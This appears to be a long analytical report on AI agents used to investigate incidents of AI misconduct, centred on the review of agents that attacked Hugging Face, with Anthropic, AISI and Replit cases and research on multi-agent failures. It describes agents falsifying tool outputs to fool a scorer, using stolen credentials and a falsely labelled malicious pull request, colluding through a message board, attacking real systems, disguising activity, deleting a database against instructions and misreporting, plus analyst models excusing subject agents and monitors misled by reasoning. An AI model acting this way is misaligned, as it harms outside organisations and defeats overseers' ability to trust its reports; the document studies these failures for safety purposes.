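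Even OpenAI could not find an author for nine of the fifteen messages, mostly because transcripts were missing. Three others had an author in the collection that the analysis agent overlooked. On this small sample, the agent found at most half of the existing matches, and its result alone would have put coverage at 20%. The conclusion that most of the activity was missing still held because the gap was so large. If the collection had been nearly complete, an agent that missed half the matches would have wrongly indicated that much of the activity was missing.

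On the third visit, the team told an analysis agent to search exhaustively for the sources of another 100 messages, and to try more creative methods when it failed. The agent found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, it identified the agent responsible or an automated script that the agent had written, but not the moment of posting. One message remained unexplained. METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. If the collection covered exactly 95%, a sample of 100 would produce one miss or none only about 4% of the time, so the result supports "over 95%" reasonably well but "well over 95%" less strongly.

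An agent told to keep trying until it succeeds might invent matches. That is less of a concern for the 93, because anyone can check whether the action in the transcript posts that message. The other six are easier to get wrong because they depended on clues such as the agent's name.

The transcripts also don't include everything the agents did. Some stopped early, and others had gaps because the agent's computing environment had reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity from the transcript and the agent's memory. METR therefore estimates that its transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. A separate calculation based on the resets suggests that they erased about 3–4% of the agents' activity, which fits the tracing test.

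The test can't detect communication that didn't go through the main board. Agents also left messages elsewhere in the software store and passed files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the communication in the store, and the team's sweeps suggest that the other channels carried a small minority of the total. But those sweeps had the same weakness as the others, because they depended on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising what it read.

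### Testing the timeline

The team tested its reconstructed times by hiding a known time and predicting it from the others, assuming that every step between two known times took equally long. The error was about a minute or less in 90% of cases and under five minutes in 99.8%. The worst error was about nine hours, but the fifth worst was only about 20 minutes.

METR points out that these figures overstate the method's accuracy. Known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden times were close to other known times, and the test provides little evidence about long stretches in which an agent never saw a clock. A smaller test helped address this. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions, ten of which fell between known times, and the team's estimates for those ten were accurate to within a few minutes.

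That is good enough for an hour-by-hour graph of the attack, but it may not show which agent did something first. For example, the team traced the spread of a technique for falsifying records to one agent's announcement on 9 July, but found at least three other agents that seemed to have managed it somewhat earlier. Those agents may not have publicised their work as well, or the reconstructed times may be wrong. One case appeared to predate the message board, which the team thinks was a mistake in the timing, the order of the transcript or the classification.

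### Errors from the analysts

Other errors would have happened even with perfect records. An analysis agent preparing a draft figure left out a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent compared two sets of transcripts and reported differences it had made up. When the team asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims proved unfounded when checked, though it also found some real conflicts between subject agents.

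The omission in the figure is probably the most worrying of these, because a graph with missing data looks complete and gives readers no reason to check it. A sceptical reader can at least ask for the passages behind an invented difference. The team could have caught the omission by comparing the number of records in the figure with the number it had supplied, without having to understand the transcripts.

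The wording of a question also greatly changed the answers. One sweep estimated that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Some earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted other ways of tampering with the scorer. METR thinks the 20% figure is too low because the classifier interpreted the question narrowly. Both figures could be accurate answers to slightly different questions.

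Some write-ups left out the key fact. In one case, other agents pressed a subject agent to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task. The analysis agent reported that the subject agent had decided to run it, but didn't make clear whether the analysis agent had confirmed that the experiment took place. The investigators added this example to their report after leaving OpenAI, when they could no longer check the transcript.

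The investigators lost track of some evidence themselves. METR quotes one piece of reasoning without being sure which agent wrote it, and mentions early sweeps that the team "no longer recall". Requiring a transcript and line number with every quotation would have prevented the first problem, whether a person or an agent was taking the notes.

The team adjusted its prompts during the investigation, which improved the results somewhat. Greenblatt says the team also tried to make the agents lay out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to check. Even so, he describes their output as often wrong, overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand. He half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for low-quality AI output.

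### Falsified records

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, contain false command outputs that the subject agents produced while looking for ways to fool the scorer. The team had already run two sweeps for deception before its third visit. The first covered 10 to 30 transcripts. If 7% of transcripts contain a false output, a random sample of 10 will include none almost half the time, and a random sample of 30 will include none about 10% of the time. The actual sample wasn't purely random, because it included some transcripts that an OpenAI researcher had picked out. The second sweep covered all 285 transcripts the team then had, but the analysis agents were told to look for attempts to deceive or evade *humans*. The subject agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, so an analysis agent that followed its instructions closely had a reason to leave these cases out.

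On the third visit, follow-up work on an earlier sweep found some false outputs. The team then wrote a new sweep for tampering and identified the 96 transcripts by analyzing its results further. The new sweep missed some cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the message board. That transcript was one of the most important in the collection. METR suspects that the falsification was often too complicated for the classifiers to detect, though gaps in the transcripts may also have hidden some of it.

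This finding came late because the early samples were small, the second brief directed attention elsewhere, and the classifiers missed cases even when the team asked the right question. More transcripts would have fixed only the sample size.

The team had some reasons to doubt that larger or subtler falsification had occurred. To falsify an output, an agent first had to take preparatory steps visible in its transcript. The agents also made no apparent attempt to disguise their chain of thought. When a test worked, they often celebrated in their reasoning, so an investigator could see from one part of the transcript that another part was false. METR also argues that agents capable of erasing all traces would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind, and it found none. This last argument is weaker because the search relied on the same classifiers that missed known cases.

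OpenAI gives a more reassuring account in its own report, saying that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its "graders or monitors ultimately see". But METR says that the agents altered outputs in the transcripts it was reading. The two organisations published on the same day, and METR's team had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

Both statements could be true. OpenAI may keep separate logs for its graders and monitors, or it may mean that nobody changed the log afterward, so the log accurately records a false output. An investigator needs to know which. If a separate log exists, comparing it with the 96 transcripts would show what the agents had changed and might reveal cases that the sweep missed. If OpenAI only means that the logs were intact, protecting them from later edits won't stop an agent from putting false information into them.

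### The misleading pull request

During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft pull request (a proposed code change) to a private Hugging Face repository. It titled the request "Draft: CI diagnostics" and described the contents as temporary network diagnostics. (CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic testing of new code.) To an engineer at Hugging Face, this would have looked like a colleague's routine check.

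An analysis agent read the transcript and wrote up the episode without clearly saying that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR calls this write-up "substantially misleading". The team then had another analysis agent review the behaviour. It said that the first agent might have *overstated* how concerning the behaviour was, because the subject agent had the message board's approval and, as far as it knew, might also have had the repository owner's.

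Neither excuse holds up. The message board's approval couldn't authorise anything, because the board consisted of other agents that were cheating on the same benchmark and mostly taking part in the same attack. An agent with the owner's permission would hardly have needed stolen credentials or a false description. But both excuses make sense to a reader who accepts the subject agents' view of events in the transcript. These agents gave each other assignments, asked for consent and issued vetoes, and some of them treated the board as a legitimate authority. The second analysis agent seems to have accepted the board's authority along with the rest of their story.

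The review therefore moved the conclusion further from the truth. An investigator who counted opinions would have seen two analysts agree that there was nothing very serious. But both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and judged the same first-person account, so there was little reason to expect the second to disagree if the first was wrong. A better review might have withheld the subject agent's reasoning and shown only its actions, which are much harder to interpret charitably: it used a stolen credential, submitted harmful code, and gave a false description.

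The charitable interpretation is sometimes correct. In another transcript, a subject agent chose one method over another partly because it would look "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that the subject agent was worried about an automated filter, not a person. That may well be right, but only someone who understands the surrounding transcript can tell. An analyst that always prefers the innocent explanation will be right in every innocent case, so it will look reliable if spot checks happen to cover mostly those cases.

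METR was concerned that its analysts might have made the subject agents look less deceptive, more impressive and better coordinated than they were. These biases could come from taking the subject agents' own accounts at face value, because those agents often described their work in terms of teams, owners and deadlines even when they were poorly coordinated. For example, one agent asked for objections to a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for them.

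The first bias is most likely to have affected the finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive humans. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own reviews, but those covered millions of runs, so models presumably did most of the reading there too. If those models also tend to sympathise with the agents they read about, as GPT-5.6 Sol does, OpenAI's agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

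### Could the analysts have been lying?

The investigators wrote that they "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied" in some of its analysis. They thought reading about agents working together might make an analysis agent more likely to collude. They saw no specific evidence of lying in the two accounts of the pull request.

A pattern of errors would be better evidence of whether the analyst was careless or dishonest than a single misleading write-up, which either kind of analyst could produce. Carelessness should affect dull topics, as it did with the incomplete figure, as much as embarrassing ones. Deception should show up mostly where the truth would damage the subject agents, but an honest analyst that sympathises with those agents would also make most of its errors there. To distinguish sympathy from deception, researchers could give the analyst invented transcripts that separate the narrator's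 sympathies from the damaging facts, for example by having a critical observer describe an agent's misconduct. A merely sympathetic analyst should adopt the observer's criticism, while one that was protecting other agents should still play down the misconduct.

Greenblatt considers it a mitigating factor that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage. This is a fair reason to use the findings provisionally, but it gives little reassurance about findings that would look the same whether or not there was sabotage, such as a sweep that reports almost no deception of humans.

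### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The two reports differ on the motive for the attack. OpenAI presents it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. METR says that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, and that many were already confident their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

METR's figures come from an analysis of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. The analysis agents tagged 97 of them as interested in the scorer, and 89 as interested in task solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. They classified the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to inspect these classifications carefully, and believe the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

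Of the 100 agents, 97 had one tag and 89 had the other, so at least 86 had both, which leaves little room for a sharp disagreement. The claim about the *main* motive depends on how an analysis agent ranked reasons that the subject agents often gave together. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the attack. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have begun two days earlier, when PHASEONE10841 was trying to access a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. The dataset might have contained solutions, clues about scoring or both.

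METR's account still seems more plausible for the agents that joined later. An agent that can compute the flag has little use for a stolen one, but it has a strong reason to find out what else the scorer checks. This argument relies on what the agents knew and were trying to do on the message board, which is better documented than the ranking of their motives. As a repair, removing the impossible tasks would help under either account, but hiding the solutions more carefully would do little about agents that already had the flags.

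METR says the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July found two that worked. OpenAI says there were 14, and that the agent confirmed the accounts had write access. Someone with the transcript could probably settle this disagreement in minutes, but the question about motives is harder to resolve.

### Is oversight falling behind?

The investigation led Greenblatt to think that incidents are getting harder to understand faster than models are getting better at investigating them. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but this wasn't enough. Each one could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and he suspects they also struggled to get useful analysis from their sub-agents.

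A single incident can't establish a trend, and much of the trouble in this one came from circumstances that a better model would not have changed. The team had records of less than a third of the relevant activity for its first two visits, and three people had six days on site. With the full records from the start, they might have found PHASEONE[big] and the falsified outputs on the first visit. But the errors in the pull request case had nothing to do with missing records, and a second analyst made them worse. That is better evidence for Greenblatt's concern, because it suggests that running more copies of the same model won't necessarily improve oversight.

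Despite the AI's errors, people could not have done the work in the time available without it. Greenblatt also thinks that the team understood the overall story and got a pretty good picture of how the agents reasoned about some important topics, such as helping each other and knowing that their behaviour was unwanted. These behaviours appear in many transcripts, so a sweep can miss a good number of cases and still give the right impression. The results are much less reliable for rare events, such as an attempt to deceive a human.

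Greenblatt expects future investigations to be harder. They may involve more agents, or agents far more capable than people, and the analysts may also have reasons to mislead. He also warns that future models may do most of their reasoning in activations, the numbers inside the model, instead of in words. In this investigation, investigators could confirm the false outputs relatively easily because the agents wrote down that they were testing them. Without that written reasoning, an investigator would have only the commands and the outputs, and the agents had learned to falsify the outputs.

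## Other incidents in which AI systems did the analysis

The METR and Redwood team had six days, one main model, and records that OpenAI supplied. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute also used AI to review incidents in the summer of 2026. They worked in different enough circumstances that their reviews show which of the team's problems also occur elsewhere.

### Which model read the records

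Hugging Face investigated the attack before anyone knew whose agents were behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the model helped detect the break-in from a combination of alerts. People may have been slower to respond. The attackers spread through several clusters of servers over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was to ensure that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

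Hugging Face ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands and malicious code. The filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

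METR had met similar filters, but OpenAI could switch them off. A victim usually has no such arrangement, so Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready before an incident. A refusal that stops a whole investigation is obvious, but in a delegation tree, a filter might stop only the few readers whose batches contain the worst material. If the coordinator left those refusals out of its summary, the investigator would see no evidence of misconduct and might conclude that there was none.

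If the commercial models hadn't refused, Hugging Face might have used an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents. It avoided this by luck, because it didn't know which model had attacked it and couldn't have deliberately chosen an unrelated one.

Anthropic used its model Claude to examine Claude. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Around the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught agents targeting real people and organisations during one of its tests, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

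| Investigator | Records | Model that read them | Subject agents | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions | GLM-5.2 | OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Worked with outside forensic specialists |
| OpenAI | Millions of training and test runs | Not named | The same models, and earlier training runs | Had CrowdStrike validate key findings |
| Anthropic | 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts | Claude, at least in the larger search | Four Claude models | Studied three of the four incidents in depth |
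| AISI | 122 runs | Not named in its public summary | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Experts analysed runs alongside the automated scan |

### What the searches missed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. The attack happened in January, although Anthropic had said in July that the earliest incidents were from April.

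Anthropic says it relied on an agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search left out some of them, so the agent never had the chance to assess them. OpenAI's first collection for METR had a similar gap. Both gaps came to light because outsiders needed the records.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

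Finding all four incidents again is a useful but small check. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, so the search could work very well on that kind of incident and badly on others. The first stage would also drop a transcript in which an agent tampered with its own test environment without mentioning a web address. The result is decent evidence that Claude rarely attacked outsiders over the internet, but much weaker evidence about other misconduct.

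On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project.

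Claude Mythos 5 made 43 runs, including nine of those ten. Someone who read ten of the 43 at random would have had about a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the nine. AISI's main finding therefore doesn't depend much on how well its scanner worked, though its count of 19 might.

Hugging Face had only partial records of the intrusion. While fighting it off, the company recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they had broken into and used as a base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of the technical timeline that Hugging Face released in late July. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, and matched them with its own platform's logs. At a minute per action, one person could check them all in about 300 hours. A small team could finish in a couple of weeks, which was never possible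 with METR's transcripts.

Much of the work also suited AI. The agents had encrypted their attack code and split it into pieces, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of it. Errors in that task are easy to notice because a wrong encryption key usually produces gibberish. It is harder to verify that real damage has been correctly distinguished from decoys, and Hugging Face doesn't explain in its first disclosure how people checked this.

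The best check on Hugging Face's reconstruction came from OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and it contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's internal software store. The two companies had reached the same findings from separate records before they shared them, so their agreement is strong evidence for the reconstruction.

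The records still limited what Hugging Face could see. Its summary describes the attacker as "the agent", but METR later counted about 700 agents. Hundreds of agents sending commands through one captured computer could easily look like a single attacker.

### Why the accounts of the motive differ

Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions, though it presented this as an inference. Its evidence was reasonable, since the only customer content the attackers accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test's challenges and solutions.

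METR later found that many agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its logs, because an agent looking for answers would probably open the same datasets as one looking for clues about scoring. The difference shows up in the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, which OpenAI held.

OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, so missing records don't explain why it also wrote about theft. Most of the agents that METR sampled had both motives, so OpenAI and METR probably differed only over which motive to put first.

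OpenAI and Hugging Face both give cheating on a test as the agents' motive, but Hugging Face may well have taken that idea from OpenAI, in which case its account adds little independent evidence. On 16 July, Hugging Face offered no motive and didn't know which model had attacked it. By the time it published its timeline, OpenAI had explained that the agents were taking a test, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

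The later finding also lost its qualifications as it spread. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, told his readers that the attack "wasn't about stealing the answers" but about learning how the scorer worked. That overstates the finding, because some agents seemed to be mainly after solutions or records of other attempts. Willison's summary shows that people, as well as AI systems, can drop qualifications when they summarize.

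### Taking an agent's word for it

Anthropic made a more serious mistake about what its agents were thinking. In July, it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of a simulation. Its evidence was that Claude kept writing in its chain of thought that nothing was real. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

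Mythos 5 reasoned oddly about whether to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. It recognized that this would be a real attack if done on the real internet, but concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers it had reached gave the year as 2026. It uploaded the package, and fifteen real systems installed it.

Anthropic withdrew the claim in its later assessment. It said it should have avoided such strong statements about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic now thinks Claude was reckless and interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on.

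Several experiments led to this change. In one, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

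Researchers also reran an internal research model from points in the transcript of another incident, in which it had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. In July, Anthropic had cited the fact that it stopped as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models, but in the reruns the model usually continued the attack. A transcript records only one of the things a model might have done, so even a perfect reading of it can give the wrong idea of how the model tends to behave. METR couldn't run this test on most of the Hugging Face attackers because OpenAI had deactivated their model.

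Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. This suggests that an investigator may get a better judgement from a closely related model by withholding the subject's account of events. However, the copies presumably also lacked the original instructions, which falsely stated that there was no internet access. Some of the improvement may have come from removing that statement, and the experiment, as Anthropic summarises it, doesn't separate the two effects.

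AISI was more careful about the same model, writing in its summary that it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis so far gave a mixed picture. Its case also shows that a conclusion about one incident transfers poorly to another. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in the four incidents it reviewed, but in AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged a code change it had proposed.

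An agent's account is even less reliable when it is the only one available. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite his instructions not to change anything. According to his posts on X at the time, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he pressed the button to restore it anyway and it worked. The agent also said that it had panicked, which no record could confirm. Investigators can safely ask an agent where to look, as long as they check its answers against evidence the agent didn't write.

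### Looking for causes in training

OpenAI, unlike Hugging Face and METR, could examine the training of the model behind most of the attack. It reviewed the chains of thought, actions and final answers from past training and test runs. OpenAI says this covered millions of runs, so people can't have read more than a tiny share.

The review found cases in which training had rewarded misconduct. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it, and received full credit. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted control of the computer and used that to change the time, which also earned a reward. In other runs, agents left notes in shared storage, and later agents found them and worked out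 that they could use the storage to collaborate.

According to the review, cheating and attempts to probe the computing environment increased during the training runs that OpenAI examined. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as passing data, rose sharply.

A classifier that misses half of all cases throughout training will undercount them but still show the rise. The trend could mislead, however, if the classifier's recall changes during training. A model that learns to write more openly about its cheating would appear to cheat more, even if its behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI says hindsight helped it improve recall for this kind of behaviour, but it gives no figure for recall at any stage. The individual examples are stronger evidence, because someone with access could check whether the agent copied the software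 and whether the system rewarded it.

Outsiders haven't examined how OpenAI carried out this review. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but Redwood Research notes that it and METR excluded the company's investigation process from their work.

Anthropic also looked into its training and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training runs but didn't become more common as training went on. In a separate test, more training on good behaviour reduced it. That is useful for a repair, but it doesn't establish what caused the problem.

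### Testing repairs on the last incident

Both developers asked whether their monitoring systems would have caught what happened. OpenAI says its current system, in which a model reads other models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also took a reviewing model that it already offers to customers and tested it on runs from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

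These results are encouraging, but OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so catching it is only weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new one. The results also don't include how often the monitor raises false alarms, which matters because a monitor that flagged everything would pass the same test.

In Anthropic's equivalent test, a new monitor that reads the chain of thought caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most concerning. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. METR's analysis agents had similarly adopted the views of the agents they were reading about, so the problem isn't limited to GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards did better. For example, filters that look for cyberattacks would have blocked all three main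 incidents, so a developer probably shouldn't rely only on monitors that read reasoning.

Changes to the models are harder to verify. Anthropic simulated the PyPI incident and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The test therefore can't show whether they would have stopped in a real environment.

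OpenAI is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in its infrastructure, and plans to have agents attack its defences continuously. This work is safer to delegate than judging motive, because a successful break-in proves that a weakness exists. But if the agents find nothing, an attacker built on a different model might still find a way in.

Better detection alone wouldn't have been enough. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack began, a conventional security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the right test and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board, but said there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule addresses the June mistake more directly than better analysis would.

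### What case reports can't show

None of these cases gives an error rate for AI investigators. Counting published corrections is a poor substitute, because an organisation that never rechecked its findings would have no corrections to publish and would seem more accurate. Anthropic, for example, corrected the number of incidents, the date of the earliest one, and its account of what Claude believed, mostly because it kept investigating.

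There was also no comparison group, because nobody gave the same records to a team working without AI or to a second model from another developer. Hugging Face's estimate that the analysis took hours instead of days is plausible, but the company didn't time anyone doing the work by hand. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the same attack, but they had different records and questions, so the results can't show whether an unrelated model does better. People would also be an imperfect standard, as OpenAI's decision in June shows.

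The organisations also chose what to publish, and three of the four were reporting on agents they had run themselves. Anthropic's first account was more flattering than the one its own researchers later replaced it with. Anthropic also released the full PyPI transcript so that outsiders could analyse it themselves, but for most of these incidents the public has to rely on the examples the organisation chose.

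Companies that searched their records and found nothing, or never searched, are mostly absent from this evidence. Incidents that are hard to notice are mostly absent too. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed. When an AI search misses an incident completely, there is no case report unless someone finds the incident another way, as Anthropic did with its fourth incident.

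## Experiments on teams of agents: how mistakes spread under delegation

None of the incident reviews compared a team of agents with a single agent working on the same records. Experimenters can make that comparison because they choose the task and know the right answer in advance. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. Teams and single agents got the same prompts, tools and total budget.

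### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues use the term "independent team" for agents that work alone and whose answers the system joins without comparing them. A centralised team works like a small delegation tree, in which a coordinator hands out the work, checks the results and combines them. The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4.

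The figures are estimates, based on token counts in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents already failed 53% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also define error amplification for whole tasks, as the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails. They put this at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, though their average success rates give slightly lower ratios. On average, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, independent teams 37.0% and centralised teams 46.3%, so independent teams failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents and centralised teams about 1.01 times as often.

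A coordinator therefore seems to remove most of the loss from splitting up the work, but on average the team still does no better than one agent. It isn't clear whether checking causes the improvement, because a coordinator also decides who does what and can send agents back for another round, and the experiment changes all of this at once.

### Tasks that suit a team

The results varied greatly between tasks. The last column of this table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best.

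| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Change across the four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −70% to −39% |

In the financial task, agents could work in parallel, with one reading a company's regulatory filings, another reading the news and a third looking at its operations. In the Minecraft task, agents had to craft objects, and each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. Centralised teams gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, then used much of their budget on messages about both.

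Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but their strictest statistical test supports only the claim that success rates are higher on tasks that single agents do well. The evidence that adding agents helps *less* on those tasks is weaker, although the threshold did hold in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks. Single-agent success clearly doesn't fully determine whether a team helps. Single agents did about equally badly at financial analysis and command-line tasks, yet a centralised team helped with one and hurt with the other.

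The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for the task. METR's analysis agents could use far more, so an investigator would probably lose less to coordination than the Minecraft teams did.

### Bad briefs and missing checks

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways teams of agents fail. Six expert annotators examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and refined their categories over several rounds, ending with 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Problems with the specification or design of the system, such as an agent ignoring the task's requirements, made up 44.2% of failures. Misalignment between agents, such as one agent withholding information another needed, made up 32.3%. The other 23.5% were failures of verification, such as stopping before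 anyone had checked the result.

Two repairs to ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, raised its success rate. Clearer roles improved it by 9.4%, and an added verification step improved it by 15.6%. The verification step helped more even though verification failures were the smallest group, so counting failures by type is a poor way to choose a repair. The reason may be that a final check also catches errors that began with a bad instruction.

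*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies only communication failures, and can assign a run several labels because causes can interact. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often teams recover from the same problems.

Some failures start with incomplete instructions to a sub-agent. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a coordinator built AI agents for practical jobs such as compliance review, and delegated the coding to a sub-agent that received only what the coordinator wrote to it. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the coordinator had a detail that the finished product needed but never passed it on. This count excludes details that the coordinator passed on too late, so the true rate may be higher. Compliance builds with this problem averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for other compliance builds, though harder jobs could have caused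 both the omissions and the low scores.

*PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests how well models write instructions for a team of agents. Models leave out background that a sub-agent needs, or tell it to write a file that belongs to another agent. Some put the instruction to read a file inside the file itself. Models also give sub-agents information meant for another agent. In an investigation, that could do as much harm as leaving something out, because a second reader who has been told what the first one concluded is no longer an independent check.

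An investigator may get no warning of this. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing teams of agents, runs that end in a wrong answer often finish without an error message.

### What summaries lose

A good brief doesn't help much if the reports that come back leave out what matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this loss of information with 56 small text games whose rules players have to work out. In one game, lamps show the correct settings for two dials, but nothing on the screen explains this. A note of at most 300 characters is enough to convey a game's rules, since an agent that receives them in such a note nearly always does well.

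Liu compared an agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models did worse in the chain. For most of them, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience.

To find the cause, Liu varied what the agents could see. These are the scores out of 5 for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its chain lost the most:

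| What each new player has | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every attempt | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had made all the attempts itself, so changing agents did not itself hurt performance. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Agents left out observations they couldn't yet make sense of, so later agents that might have understood those observations never saw them.

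Writing from the full record recovered 70% of the loss in these ten games, and 82% in the corresponding test of GPT-6 Astra. Both figures are probably too high, because Liu chose the games with the largest losses, which presumably included some where the chain had been unlucky and would have done better on another try. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered about 61% of its loss.

Better instructions hardly helped. When Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, the score was 1.57, slightly below the 1.65 for the plain request. Allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, perhaps because the longer notes had room for observations the writer didn't yet understand.

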